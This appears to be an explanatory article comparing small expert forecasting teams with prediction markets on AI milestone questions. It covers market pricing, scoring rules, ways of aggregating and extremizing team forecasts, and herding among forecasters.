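# Can small expert teams beat prediction markets on AI capability milestones?

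## What is being compared, and how forecasts are scored

Traders on public exchanges forecast progress in artificial intelligence (AI) by buying and selling contracts on whether a model will pass some test by some date. Volunteers post probabilities on forecasting websites. Researchers, some of whom work at the companies that build the models, publish estimates. Economists and psychologists have long asked whether a few well-chosen people can forecast better than an open market, and AI is one of the newer and more awkward cases.

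The argument for markets goes back to Friedrich Hayek, who held in 1945 that prices combine knowledge scattered among many people. The magazine Asterisk (2026) traces this argument from Hayek to a 2007 statement in which Kenneth Arrow, Daniel Kahneman and others urged wider use of prediction markets. Much of the evidence for small, selected groups comes from a forecasting tournament on world events that IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, ran from 2011 to 2015. Fan, Sun and Zhao (2026), in *Whether Is Not When*, counted 1.24 billion trades on the exchange Polymarket between November 2022 and September 2026, in contracts with a face value of about $110 billion. Little of this trading concerns AI. Asterisk found dozens of AI markets on Polymarket and its rival Kalshi, with about $25 million in trading volume, compared with $3.8 billion across 2,821 markets on wars, epidemics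 and similar risks.

### Markets, polls and teams

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay a fixed sum if an event happens and nothing otherwise. *Crowd Prediction Systems* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2024) gives the standard example: if a contract pays $1 when the Republican wins the US presidential election and it trades at $0.30, the market forecast is about 30%. Someone who puts the chance at 40% expects 40 cents back for every 30 spent, so they buy and push the price up, while someone who puts it at 20% sells. Reading the price as a probability assumes that traders are neutral about risk and ignore the time value of money. The second assumption is doubtful for an AI contract that settles in a year, because the stake could have earned interest elsewhere.

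According to Polymarket's documentation, a new market has no price until one trader bids, say, $0.60 for a Yes share and another bids $0.40 for a No share. The bids add up to a dollar, which the exchange turns into one share of each kind. After that, the site displays the midpoint between the highest bid and the lowest asking price. With a bid of $0.34 and an ask of $0.40, it shows 37%, although someone buying immediately pays $0.40 and someone selling immediately gets $0.34. If the gap is wider than $0.10, the site shows the price of the last trade, which may be old if there is little trading. Some markets use an automated market maker, a program that always quotes a price, instead of matching traders with each other. Anyone who compares a team with "the market" therefore has to choose which price to use, and the choice can matter when there is little trading.

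In a prediction poll, people state probabilities without trading, an organiser combines them by a formula, and each person receives an accuracy score once the outcome is known. If one forecaster says 40% and another 10%, a plain average gives 25%, while an average weighted by track record is closer to the forecast of the person with the better record. Prediction markets and polls can both produce a crowd forecast, which is the combined forecast of a large, open group.

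A small expert team is a few to a few dozen forecasters, chosen for subject knowledge or past accuracy, whose forecasts are combined. The best-known forecasters chosen for accuracy are superforecasters, the name that the Good Judgment Project, a research team that won the IARPA forecasting tournament, gave to the top 2% of its forecasters each season. They usually have no special knowledge of AI. An in-house forecaster, such as the OpenAI researcher Alex Wei, works for the organisation whose results are being forecast or sees its unpublished results. In Sequoia Capital's interview *OpenAI's IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, Wei recalled a colleague asking, in Wei's first week, when a model would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the yearly contest for high-school students. Wei thought 2025 was really unlikely, but OpenAI's model reached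 the gold standard that July. Wei mentioned no probability, so the forecast can't be scored.

These groups overlap. Superforecasters can trade on Polymarket. Google and Microsoft have run internal prediction markets, whose prices are both in-house forecasts and market prices.

### What people forecast about AI

Many questions are about whether a model will reach a given benchmark score by a given date. A 2025 Polymarket contract, reproduced by the data site Struct, lists three such milestones: GPT-5 scoring above 40% on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert academic knowledge; any model reaching 90% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems; and any model reaching 85% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles. It also lists a contest result, gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Other contracts are about release dates or which company leads. Struct's *Which company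 has best AI model end of 2026* shows that the question of which company leads is settled by the Arena leaderboard, which ranks models by users' votes, with alphabetical order of company names as the final tiebreak. Asterisk argues that Arena is not a credible measure of quality and that Kalshi's weekly version of this bet is too short-lived to inform any decision.

Broad thresholds such as human-level AI need definitions that can be checked. One long-running definition of "weakly general" AI requires a single system to pass a version of the Turing test, reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, and explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play. Forecasters using this definition are predicting when the last of these requirements will be met, which could be the video game.

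Election forecasts are much easier to evaluate than AI forecasts because elections are numerous and have fixed dates and official counts. AI questions are few, and they are not independent, since one strong new model can settle a batch of them in a week. A forecaster with a good record on twenty AI questions may have been right about only two or three underlying developments.

Deadlines add a second difficulty, because a price on "X by June" reflects both whether traders expect X to happen and when. Fan and colleagues illustrate this with the US strike on Iran of 28 February 2026. A week earlier, the contract for a strike by 28 February stood at 0.20 and the one for 31 December at 0.75. Traders thought a strike was likely, but gave it only a 27% chance (0.20/0.75) of coming by the end of February if it came by 31 December. Across 338 such sets of contracts on geopolitical conflicts, about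 one eighth of the information in prices concerned timing. One day before the news broke, prices were on the right side of 50% for 56% of 208 unscheduled events that did happen, and for all 51 central-bank decisions in a comparison group. The study includes no AI events, but a model launch resembles a strike more than a rate decision because outsiders seldom know the date.

How a forecast is scored also depends on the question's wording. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) reports that Google and OpenAI both announced experimental models that solved five of the six IMO problems that year, just enough for gold. Prediction markets had different rules for what counted as an AI gold. The $1 million Polymarket contract on Struct named two prize bodies as its sources, the IMO Grand Challenge and the AI Mathematical Olympiad prize, and in the last trades on the page Yes sold for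 a tenth of a cent. Kalshi's *AI wins IMO gold medal this year* relied on the Grand Challenge committee and the trading firm XTX Markets. A play-money market, *Will an AI win a gold medal on International Math Olympiad*, required only that reliable publications report a gold-level score within a month and that the AI keep to the human time limits. Traders who sold the Polymarket contract down to nearly nothing were forecasting what the two prize bodies would certify, and could have fully accepted that the models had solved the problems. Epoch AI also concluded that the result revealed little about progress, because the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve and the sixth was far harder.

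Formal disputes are rare. *What Prediction-Market Contracts Reveal at Launch* (Mahrous, 2026) found that 1,634 of 529,408 Polymarket markets (0.31%) were challenged, though these accounted for 5.8% of trading volume in the full sample. Each extra school grade of reading difficulty in the contract text was associated with 23% higher odds of a dispute. Contracts with no identifiable source for the outcome had about five times the odds of a dispute as those that settle from a mechanical data feed. These are correlations, but they suggest that AI contracts may be more prone to disputes, since their definitions tend to be long and few official sources report the outcomes. On Kalshi a staff member makes the final decision, as Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* explains, while on Polymarket holders of a crypto token called UMA vote on disputed outcomes.

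AI companies decide what the public learns and when. Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren't Impressed* describes firms quietly testing unreleased models on the 2025 problems and announcing their own unofficial medals after the closing ceremony. Struct's contract *Claude Mythos released by* does not count a closed beta of that model, made by the AI company Anthropic, as a release, so customers could be using it while the contract stays open. A related Struct contract also accepts any model that Anthropic officially describes as "Mythos-class". A dispute outside AI involved a similar gap between an event and its disclosure. The company Strategy sold 32 bitcoin between 26 and 31 May 2026 and disclosed the sale on 1 June, and a contract on a sale by 31 May resolved to No, according to Protos' *Strategy's BTC sale sends Polymarket into disarray* (2026). The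 Block's *Polymarket's UMA vote upholds 'No' outcome on Strategy bitcoin sale market* reports that the token holders' final vote upheld that outcome.

### Scoring a forecast

The Brier score is the squared gap between the stated probability *p* and the outcome *o*, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, averaged over questions:

Brier score = average of (*p* − *o*)²

A perfect Brier score is 0, and a forecaster who always says 50% gets 0.25. Some studies, including Atanasov and colleagues, also add the squared error for the No side, which doubles every score and makes the range 0 to 2. The logarithmic score depends only on the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened. When calculated as minus the base-2 logarithm of that probability, it is measured in bits, and lower is again better.

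Under both scores, forecasters expect to do best by reporting the probability they believe. For example, someone who believes the chance is *q* and reports *p* expects a Brier score of (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*), which is smallest when *p* equals *q*. The scores differ in how heavily they penalize confident mistakes. In December 2021 a Kalshi contract on German COVID cases stood at 3% a week before the Omicron variant hit, and it resolved Yes. That forecast earns a Brier score of 0.94 and a logarithmic score of 5.1 bits. A forecast of 0.3% would have earned 0.99 and 8.4 bits. The extra overconfidence barely changes the Brier score but adds a large logarithmic penalty. This difference matters in AI forecasting because milestones that seemed unlikely are sometimes reached early.

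Here is an invented example, with a market and a small team on the same three questions.

| Question | Outcome | Market | Team | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will a model pass a stated benchmark score by 30 June? | Yes | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| Will a named model reach the public by 31 March? | No | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| Will an AI reach the gold standard in a stated contest? | Yes | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
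| Brier score | | 0.207 | 0.233 | 0.192 |
| Logarithmic score (bits) | | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.83 |

The market's Brier score is (0.30² + 0.20² + 0.70²)/3 = 0.207 and the team's is (0.60² + 0.50² + 0.30²)/3 = 0.233. The market does better on both measures, but three questions are too few to distinguish skill from luck.

A forecasting score also means little unless you know which questions it covers. Fan and colleagues found that 74% of Polymarket's settled yes/no markets resolved No, so someone who knew only that and gave every market a 26% chance of Yes would get a Brier score of 0.19. The same base rate inflates Polymarket's claim of 90.4% accuracy a month before settlement, which counts a market as correct whenever its price was on the right side of 50%. The team and the market have to forecast the same questions on the same day, or the difference in their scores may only reflect who had easier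 questions.

### Beating the market and adding to it

The last column of the table shows that the team scores worse than the market, but the plain average of the two scores better than the market. Much of the later evidence depends on this distinction between beating the market and improving its forecast. The squared error of an average of two forecasts equals the average of their squared errors minus a quarter of the squared gap between them. In the example, the two Brier scores average 0.220, the mean squared gap is 0.113, and a quarter of that is 0.028, which gives 0.192. A forecaster somewhat worse than the market can therefore still improve the market's forecast when the two are averaged, if they disagree enough.

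"Can a small team beat the market?" has two meanings. The team might beat the market by scoring better alone, or it might add information by improving a forecast that already uses the price. A newspaper that must print one number cares about the first, while an investor or government office that can see the price mostly cares about the second.

A forecaster can be less accurate than a market and still improve the market's forecasts when the two are combined. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) tested a system built from language models, which pools ten separate runs much as an organiser pools a team's forecasts. On 322 questions from a liquid prediction market, covering politics, economics and AI and each posed at five dates, the market's Brier score was 0.111 and the system's was 0.126. The weighted average of the two with the lowest error put 0.67 on the market and 0.33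 on the system, with a 95% interval of 0.12 to 0.47 for the system's share. Fitting these weights is a simple form of the regression tests for added information. The combined forecast scored 0.106 on questions held out of the fitting.

Adding a less accurate forecast to a better one does not always improve it. *Prediction Markets Underperform Simple Baselines For Infectious Disease Forecasting* (2026) reports that a prediction market did worse than FluSight, an ensemble of expert flu models. On the Brier and logarithmic scores, the best mix of the two put all its weight on FluSight, so the market added no useful information to the models' forecasts.

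### Where the edge might lie

Scott Alexander argues on the blog Astral Codex Ten that prediction markets are hard to beat because, over the long run, either a market does at least as well as the best expert or you can get rich by trading on the expert's word. There is good evidence for this where questions are plentiful. Crosier (2026), in *Prediction Markets Beat the Weather Forecast on Tomorrow's High Temperature*, found that after one hour of trading, Kalshi prices had an error about 10% smaller than the best single public forecast, and that the market did better in six of seven US cities. But those contracts settle within days, so a bad trader soon runs out of money. An AI contract can take a year to settle, and small errors in its price are not worth correcting. If the bid is 34 cents and the ask is 40, the market displays the midpoint, 37%. A trader who knows that the true chance is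 39% loses money on average by buying at 40 cents, so the displayed 37% doesn't change.

A second camp emphasizes selecting skilled forecasters. Atanasov and colleagues found that small crowds of proven forecasters beat crowds about three times their size in both polls and markets, and that polls and markets performed about equally well. The questions were geopolitical and the researchers ran the markets themselves, so the result does not establish how such a group would fare against Polymarket on AI questions.

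The argument for subject experts is speed. Someone who tests new models every week may see that a benchmark is about to fall before it becomes news, whereas a story must already be big to attract enough traders for a useful price, as Asterisk observes of risk markets. But Atanasov and colleagues review research finding that education, professional experience and eminence have surprisingly little to do with forecasting accuracy. Wei's doubts about 2025 also count against the experts, though they are only one person's recollection.

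The most sceptical view is that only private information gives an edge. Drew reports in *Polymarket Bets on OpenAI, Google Raise Insider Trading Suspicions* that a handful of accounts bet in December 2025 that OpenAI would release a new model by the 13th. GPT-5.2 came out on the 11th, and four of the accounts together made over $13,000. Outsiders can't tell from this whether the bets were informed or lucky. If the accounts did belong to insiders, their buying would have pushed the price towards the truth, so the market forecast that an outside team has to beat would have included some of their private information.

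## Combining a small team's forecasts: weights and extremizing

To compare a team with a market, we first have to combine its members' forecasts of an AI milestone into one probability. The simplest method is a plain average. Other methods give some members more weight or push the average towards 0 or 1, and these can help a good deal when hundreds of similar questions have resolved. Few AI questions have resolved, so the amount of past data a method needs matters as much as how well it works elsewhere.

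### How many forecasters are enough

Suppose that *n* people forecast the same thing, that each person's error has variance σ², and that the errors of any two people have correlation *r*. The variance of the sum of their errors consists of *n* variances of σ² and *n*(*n* − 1) covariances of *r*σ². Dividing by *n*² gives the variance of the average:

variance of the average = (σ²/*n*) × (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

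If the errors are unrelated (*r* = 0), the variance of the average shrinks towards zero as the group grows. If *r* is above zero, the variance never falls below *r*σ², because averaging can't remove an error that everyone shares. With *r* = 0.5, the average of five people's forecasts has 0.60 of one person's variance, and the average of 500 has 0.501. A team of five therefore matches a crowd of 500 if its members' individual error variance is about 16% lower, meaning their typical errors are about 9% smaller. The table gives the same comparison for other correlations.

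| Correlation *r* | Variance, five people | Variance, 500 people | How much lower the five members' own variance must be |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.200 | 0.002 | 99% |
| 0.2 | 0.360 | 0.202 | 44% |
| 0.5 | 0.600 | 0.501 | 16% |
| 0.8 | 0.840 | 0.800 | 5% |

So the case for small teams depends heavily on how much forecasters' errors overlap. There is reason to expect a lot of overlap on AI questions, since forecasters read the same announcements and leaderboards, and some copy each other. The value of 0.5 is only an illustration.

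The formula also implies that a group of *n* gets (*n* − 1)/*n* of the maximum variance reduction from averaging, whatever the correlation. Three people therefore get two thirds of it, and five get 80%. This fits Libby and Blashfield's (1978) finding that most of the benefit comes from the first three judges.

All of this assumes that everyone's errors have the same variance, that every pair's errors are equally correlated, and that this correlation is the same in the team as in the crowd. The last assumption may fail for a team of colleagues from one laboratory. If their errors correlate at 0.8 while the crowd's correlate at 0.5, averaging five of their forecasts only reduces the error variance to 0.84 of one member's. To match the crowd, each member's variance has to be 40% lower than a crowd member's. The formula also leaves out bias. If everyone expects progress to be slower than it is,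 averaging does not remove that error, however many people take part.

### Equal weights and the best few

An equal-weight average needs no track record, but many people underrate it. In *The Wisdom of Small Crowds*, Mannes, Soll and Larrick (2012) asked 96 adults how far off the average of five forecasters would be, and 67 said it would be as far off as the typical member. The average usually does better than that, because some forecasts are too high and others too low. Its drawback is that it gives a novice as much weight as a specialist.

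The opposite approach, following whoever has the best record, works less well than one might think. Sung Won Sohn was the most accurate of roughly 50 economists in a Wall Street Journal survey covering the second half of 2005. For the first half of 2006, Sohn's forecasts of growth and inflation ranked 34th and 32nd.

Mannes, Soll and Larrick also tested a compromise, averaging only the few people with the best records. They used 31,700 laboratory estimates of things like temperatures and prices, and about 28,000 forecasts of six US economic indicators that professionals made between 1969 and 2009. Among the professionals, the plain average of the whole panel had errors 21% smaller than a typical member's. Following the one person with the best cumulative record reduced errors by only 10%. Averaging the three with the best record in the previous survey reduced them by 25%, slightly better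 than the whole panel. In the laboratory data, teams chosen on a single past question never beat the average of everyone, and teams chosen on a longer record needed seven members to beat it.

The margins can be so thin that adding one member determines whether a selected group beats the full panel. When a panel of eleven economists forecast a US interest rate, the average of all their forecasts missed by 0.48 percentage points. The average of the top two from the previous survey missed by 0.51, the top three by 0.47 and the top six by 0.46.

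Select groups did much better in a study with far more data. In *The Wisdom of Smaller, Smarter Crowds*, Goldstein, McAfee and Suri studied an online fantasy soccer game in which each manager names a captain every week, whose points count double. They ranked 61,635 managers by predicted skill, using only earlier seasons, and let groups of them vote on the captain. Copying a randomly chosen manager's captain earned 212 points over the season on average, and the vote of all 61,635 earned about 280. Every top-ranked group of 10,000 or fewer earned more than 300, although only 7% of the top 10,000 managers reached 300 on their own. Giving the better managers extra weight in the vote added very little.

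Goldstein and colleagues also worked out when adding a member helps a group. If members' errors are independent and equally noisy, a newcomer helps as long as their edge over a coin toss is at least about half the group's average edge. A group whose members are right 70% of the time gains from adding someone who is right 60% of the time, but not someone who is right 59%. When errors are correlated, a newcomer cancels less noise, and in a large group the required edge rises towards the members' average. A team forecasting AI milestones may therefore do better without a weaker member who reads the same sources as everyone else.

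These methods need a record long enough to separate skill from luck. Managers in the soccer game had up to six earlier seasons of 38 rounds each. AI forecasters have far fewer questions, and those questions overlap. If luck on any two of them has a correlation of 0.3, twenty questions provide about as much information as three independent ones under the variance formula (20/(1 + 19 × 0.3) = 3.0). Choosing the three forecasters with the best scores on such a record would mostly select for luck.

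### Weights from past scores and from contributions

Instead of dropping people, an organiser can weight them by past score. Budescu and Chen (2014), in *Identifying Expertise to Extract the Wisdom of Crowds*, found that this did worse than using no weights. They used data from 420 volunteers on a forecasting website who had each given probabilities for at least ten of 104 current events. The plain average had a Brier score of 0.16, compared with 0.23 for the average weighted by past scores. Nearly everyone does well on an easy question and badly on a surprising one, and volunteers chose which questions to answer, so a good score could reflect easy questions rather than skill.

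Budescu and Chen proposed weighting forecasters by how much each one adds to the group. The organiser scores the average of all the forecasts on a question, then scores the average again with one person left out. That person's contribution is the difference between the two scores, averaged over all the questions they answered. The organiser drops everyone whose contribution is not positive and weights the others in proportion to their contributions, which gives high weights to people who are right when most of the group is wrong.

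For example, suppose Ana gives an event 90%, Ben 50% and Carla 40%, and it happens. Their average is 60%, with a Brier score of 0.16. Without Ana, the average would have been 45% and the score 0.30, so Ana's contribution is 0.14. Leaving out either Ben or Carla would have improved the score, so their contributions are negative. After this one question Ana gets all the weight, even if her 90% was a lucky guess.

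With enough questions, contribution weights lowered the Brier score to 0.12, using 220 of the 420 people. An equal-weight average of the same 220 scored 0.14, so choosing the members accounted for about 60% of the gain and weighting them for the rest. In this first test, the weights for each event were based on all the other events, including later ones, which a real forecaster couldn't use. Budescu and Chen then ran the method forward in time on 90 new events, and it beat the plain average on 71. It did worse on the 16 economic questions. Chen, Budescu and colleagues (2016) later applied it to a multi-year geopolitical tournament.

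The same method gives some evidence on team size. On quarterly inflation forecasts by the European Central Bank's panel of professionals, an equal-weight average of the top six contributors was the most accurate, scoring 11% better than the whole panel's average. Teams of fewer than three did worse than the whole panel. Six was the best size in hindsight, so an organiser choosing a size in advance should expect a smaller gain. Skill was also narrow, as 41% of the forecasters helped on inflation or on economic growth but not on both. If skill is that specific in economics, a good record of forecasting benchmark scores may be weak evidence of skill at forecasting release dates.

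To calculate contribution weights, Budescu and Chen required at least ten resolved events per person, which is still a small sample. In their example of a sports league where home teams win 60% of games, someone who always backs the home team has a 37% chance of being right in no more than half of ten games. Slides from the Good Judgment Project report simulations of the method with 15 contributors and 40 practice questions. When the forecasting website Metaculus reviewed its record on AI, it counted 64 resolved yes/no questions, with 10,497 forecasts by 2,052 users. Those users averaged about five forecasts each, including revisions, so about half of them or more could not have met the ten-question minimum.

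### Weights that need no track record

Recency weights, which need only the date of each forecast, count new forecasts more than old ones or drop the old ones altogether. On the volunteers' website, 90% of people never revised their first answer, so a plain average would have included many forecasts made before important news. Suppose four members of a team gave a benchmark milestone 30% in January and a fifth gave it 70% in March, after seeing a new model. The plain average is 38%, while keeping only forecasts from the last month gives 70%. The higher figure is better if the new model really changed the odds, but it relies on one person, who may have overreacted to a launch event. A crowd of hundreds will include plenty of people who updated recently, but a team of five often has only one, so it is safer to ask all five to update.

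The evidence is mixed on whether to judge forecasters by their recent results or their whole record. In the laboratory data of Mannes and colleagues, teams chosen on their whole record beat teams chosen on their latest result. Among the professional economists, there was no clear difference. For AI, an old record may mislead because the field changes quickly, but discarding it leaves almost nothing to judge people by.

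Another approach is to also ask each person how they think the others will answer. *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (2017) proposes choosing the answer that is more popular than people predicted. Suppose 40% of a group says a company will release a model before June, but the group expected only 20% to say so. "Yes" is then surprisingly popular, so the rule selects it even though most people said "no". The reasoning is that ordinary votes favour shallow information that everyone has over specialised knowledge that few have. People with the specialised knowledge often know the common view too, so they can predict that they will be in the minority.

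Palley and Soll (2019) developed a related method for numerical estimates. Each person has some public evidence, which everyone has seen, and some private evidence. When people guess what others will say, they rely mainly on the public evidence, because they know the others have it too. Their average guess is therefore closer than their average forecast to what the public evidence alone would suggest. The gap between the two averages shows whether the private evidence raises or lowers the estimate. In the simplest version, the organiser adds this gap to the average forecast. If a team's forecasts average 40% and its members expect an average of 30% from one another, the corrected forecast is 50%.

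These methods seem well suited to AI milestones because they need no resolved questions, but they need people with good private evidence. When nobody knows whether a model will pass a test, there is no informed minority to find. With five people, the gap between their forecasts and their guesses about each other's forecasts is also noisy. If they have already discussed the question, they know each other's views, so the gap and the information it provides disappear. Nobody can apply the correction to a market price, because public exchanges don't collect traders' guesses about one another.

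For a small AI team with at most a few dozen resolved questions, the evidence favours choosing the members carefully and then averaging their forecasts equally. Extra weighting added little in the soccer data and needs the most data to get right.

### Why an average understates what a team knows

Suppose a milestone has a 50% chance before anyone looks at the evidence. One forecaster sees only a new model's coding results, another sees only its mathematics results, and each result alone would raise the chance to 70%. A 70% chance means odds of 7 to 3, so each result multiplies the odds by 7/3. If the results are independent evidence, someone who saw both would multiply the odds by 7/3 twice. The combined odds would be 49 to 9, or about 84%, whereas the average of the two forecasts is 70%.

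Extremizing means pushing the average away from the middle to make up for this. The usual formula is:

extremized forecast = *p*^*a* / (*p*^*a* + (1 − *p*)^*a*)

This raises the odds to the power *a*, so *a* = 1 changes nothing. In the example the right value is 2, because the two forecasters had separate evidence. With *n* such forecasters it would be *n*. If both forecasters had looked at the same result, the right value would be 1. Real teams fall somewhere between these extremes. With *a* = 1.5, a forecast of 0.70 becomes 0.78.

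Satopää and colleagues (2014) average the logarithms of each person's odds, then extremize the result. Log-odds are a natural scale for pooling because independent evidence multiplies the odds and therefore adds on the logarithmic scale. The plain average of 50% and 90% is 70%, but the log-odds average is 75%. This method gives confident people more influence. If four team members say 10% and one says 0.1%, the plain average is 8% and the log-odds average is 4%. A single answer of 0% would make the team's forecast 0%, so organisers have to cap extreme answers.

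Baron and colleagues (2014) gave two reasons why averaged forecasts come out too close to 50%. The first is that people keep their forecasts closer to 50% because they know others have evidence they lack. This caution is sensible for each person, but it stays in the average even when the group collectively has that evidence. The second is that random error pulls the average towards the middle when the evidence points close to 0% or 100%. Someone whose evidence warrants 98% can err upwards by two points at most but downwards by dozens. Using the median or the log-odds average largely avoids the effect of random error, but not the effect of caution. Caution matters less when team members share their evidence before they forecast, so they need less extremizing than a crowd of strangers.

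It is hard to know how far to push the combined forecast, because the organiser sees people's forecasts but not the evidence behind them. Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?*, looked for a rule that performs well in the worst case across many ways in which experts' evidence can overlap. They compared each rule's improvement over the prior, the forecast one would make before seeing any evidence, with the improvement available to someone who knew everything the experts know. With five experts, following one at random guarantees 20% of that improvement, averaging guarantees 34%, and averaging and then pushing the result away from the prior guarantees 41%.

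Their rule multiplies the average forecast's distance from the prior by a factor that approaches √3 (about 1.73) as the number of experts grows. In their example, economic growth has historically averaged 3%, and three models forecast 3.5%, 1.5% and −1%. The average forecast is 1.3%, which is 1.7 points below the prior. Multiplying that distance by √3, the factor for many experts, gives a forecast 2.9 points below the prior, or about 0.1%.

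Neyman and Roughgarden also proved that no method can do much better than plain averaging if the organiser doesn't know the prior. This is a problem for forecasting AI milestones because there is no obvious base rate for a model reaching 90% on a test that came out last year.

The guarantee also requires that each expert's evidence is worth less the more one already knows, but some evidence is worth more when combined with other evidence. One forecaster might know that a company will submit its model to a benchmark next week, and another might know how well the model performs. Neither fact alone is much help in predicting whether a record score will appear by the deadline, but together they nearly settle the question. Both forecasters could reasonably say 50%, and extremizing would leave their combined forecast at 50%.

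### When extremizing does harm

The power formula pushes forecasts away from 50%, which is right only if 50% was the starting point. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues, 2017) instead defines extremizing as moving a forecast away from the base rate. It rains on about 10% of days in Phoenix, so a 40% forecast of rain there is more extreme than a 30% one, although it is closer to 50%.

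Extremizing away from 50% instead of away from the base rate can move a forecast in the wrong direction. Suppose two forecasters start from Polymarket's 26% base rate for Yes, and independent evidence moves each of them to 40%. Someone with both pieces of evidence would forecast 56%. The power formula with *a* = 1.5 lowers the 40% average to 35%, which makes the forecast worse.

Sometimes the average is already too extreme and the organiser should pull it back, which Lichtendahl and colleagues call anti-extremizing. An average of several forecasts counts the prior several times, which extremizing undoes, but the average also gives too much weight to evidence that all the forecasters share. Both effects appear in a simple model that Lichtendahl and colleagues use, in which forecasters start with no view of an AI system's chance of passing a test and judge it from past attempts. After *s* passes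 in *n* attempts, the right forecast is (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2).

If two forecasters have each seen two attempts, all of them passes, each forecasts 75%. If they saw four different attempts, the combined evidence gives 83% and extremizing is right, but if they saw the same two, the forecast should stay at 75%. The correct forecast can also be less extreme than the average. If both saw the same two passes, and each also saw one pass and one failure that the other did not see, each forecasts 67%, but the combined record of four passes and two failures gives 63%.

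This situation is plausible for AI. A company might publicise an impressive result that every forecaster sees, while the evidence each gathers independently is mixed. Extremizing would then give the publicity even more weight.

Extremizing does the most harm on events that a team thinks unlikely. A panel of experts gave an 8.6% chance to an AI gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and it happened. The power formula with *a* = 1.5 would have turned 8.6% into 2.8%, worsening the Brier score from 0.84 to 0.94 and the logarithmic score from 3.5 to 5.2 bits. One surprise doesn't prove the formula wrong. On average, moving from 8.6% to 2.8% improves the Brier score if such events happen less than 5.7% of the time, and worsens it if they happen more often.

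The result also depends on the experts' prior, which nobody recorded. If they had started from 2% and moved up to 8.6% on separate evidence, extremizing their forecast away from 2% with the same strength would have given 17% instead of 2.8%.

An AI team also can't easily learn the right exponent from experience. Researchers in the intelligence tournament could fit weights and exponents on earlier seasons of questions. Suppose an AI team instead has only ten milestones to learn from, and gave each a 10% chance. If none happens, the best-fitting exponent is infinite. If one happens, it is 1. If two happen, it is 0.63, which pulls forecasts towards 50%. Even if 10% was exactly right and the milestones were independent, there is a 35% chance that none happens and a 26% chance that two or more do.

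The most direct evidence on AI questions comes from Metaculus, which compared two ways of combining its users' forecasts. One takes the median, with newer forecasts counting more. The other weights people by past performance and extremizes the result. On 64 yes/no questions, the weighted and extremized forecast did better, with a Brier score of 0.182 against 0.207 (lower is better). On 88 questions about quantities and dates, it did slightly worse, scoring 0.103 against 0.096 on a similar error measure. Metaculus staff explained that the median had already been overconfident on the questions it got most wrong, and that extremizing made the overconfidence worse. The comparison can't separate the effects of weighting and extremizing, and 64 questions is a small sample. In Metaculus's simulation, a perfectly calibrated forecaster would score worse than 0.207 on those questions nearly a quarter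 of the time.

### Why a market price needs different treatment

A poll average understates what people jointly know because nobody in the poll combines one person's evidence with another's, whereas traders do. Suppose one trader's evidence has moved a contract from 50% to 70%, and a second trader has independent evidence of the same strength. The second trader can see the price, so they start from 70%, conclude that the chance is 84%, and expect to profit by buying until the price gets there. Extremizing that price with *a* = 1.5 would raise it to 93%, as if there had been a third, equally strong piece of evidence.

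Actual markets can fall short of this. Traders with better information tend to bet more, which gives them more weight, but Goldstein and colleagues point out that the size of a bet also depends on wealth, tolerance for risk and enjoyment of the game. A well-informed trader with little money may not bet enough to move the price from 75%. The price alone does not show whether this has happened, so there is no general reason to adjust it in either direction.

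The time value of money distorts prices when settlement is far off. If the interest rate is 5% a year and stakes earn no interest, nobody will pay more than about 95 cents for a contract that is certain to pay a dollar in a year. That limit also applies to No shares, so a milestone that cannot happen may still trade at about 5%. This distortion looks like the compression in a poll average, but it fades as the deadline approaches. A correction should therefore depend on the interest rate and the time left, since a fixed exponent would be wrong at almost every date.

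How an organiser should combine a team's forecast with a market price depends on whether the team's forecast already includes the traders' evidence. Suppose public evidence alone would put a milestone at 20%, the market is at 30%, and the team says 50%. If the team and the traders moved away from 20% on separate evidence, the combined forecast is 63%, higher than either. If the team started from the market's 30% and added its own evidence, the combined forecast is 50%, because the team has already counted the traders' evidence. To find out which case applies, the organiser can ask members to write down their forecasts before they look at the price.

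## Herding among forecasters and traders

Herding means moving towards what others have said by more than their information justifies. A team protects itself against this by writing down its forecasts before looking at the market price. If traders have evidence that a forecaster lacks, the forecaster should then move towards the price, which is learning rather than herding. Herding makes a crowd agree more without adding information, so a crowd of thousands can know little more than a team of five.

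### Why forecasters copy each other, or refuse to

Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch described information cascades in 1992. Suppose forecasters announce one after another whether a model will pass a test by June. They start from even odds, and each has private evidence that points the right way 70% of the time. Ana's and Ben's evidence both point to yes, so they say yes. Carla's evidence points to no, but she can infer that Ana and Ben both had evidence for yes. Two pieces of evidence for yes and one for no leave a 70% chance of yes, so Carla says yes too. The next person knows that Carla would have said yes regardless, so they learn nothing from her forecast and face the same choice. A hundred people can all say yes based on the evidence of the first two.

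Cascades are often wrong. If the true answer is no, Ana and Ben are both misled 9% of the time and both right 49% of the time. Otherwise their announcements cancel out and the next two people start over. The group therefore settles on the wrong answer 9/(9 + 49) = 16% of the time, however many people take part. If 100 people each voted on their own evidence alone, the majority would be wrong less than once in 10,000 times.

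A cascade like this depends on people announcing only yes or no. If Carla posted a probability of 70%, the next person could work out that her evidence pointed to no, because evidence for yes would have produced 93%. Prediction polls and market prices are therefore less prone to cascades than public debate, where people mostly declare that a milestone will or won't arrive by 2030.

In 1990, David Scharfstein and Jeremy Stein argued that people herd to protect their reputations. In their model, able people tend to receive similar evidence because it reflects the truth, while less able people receive noise. Someone who agrees with a colleague therefore looks able, and if both are wrong, the shared mistake looks like bad luck. An AI researcher who privately puts a milestone at 40% may publicly say 10%, like everyone else on the panel, because a surprise would then embarrass them all equally.

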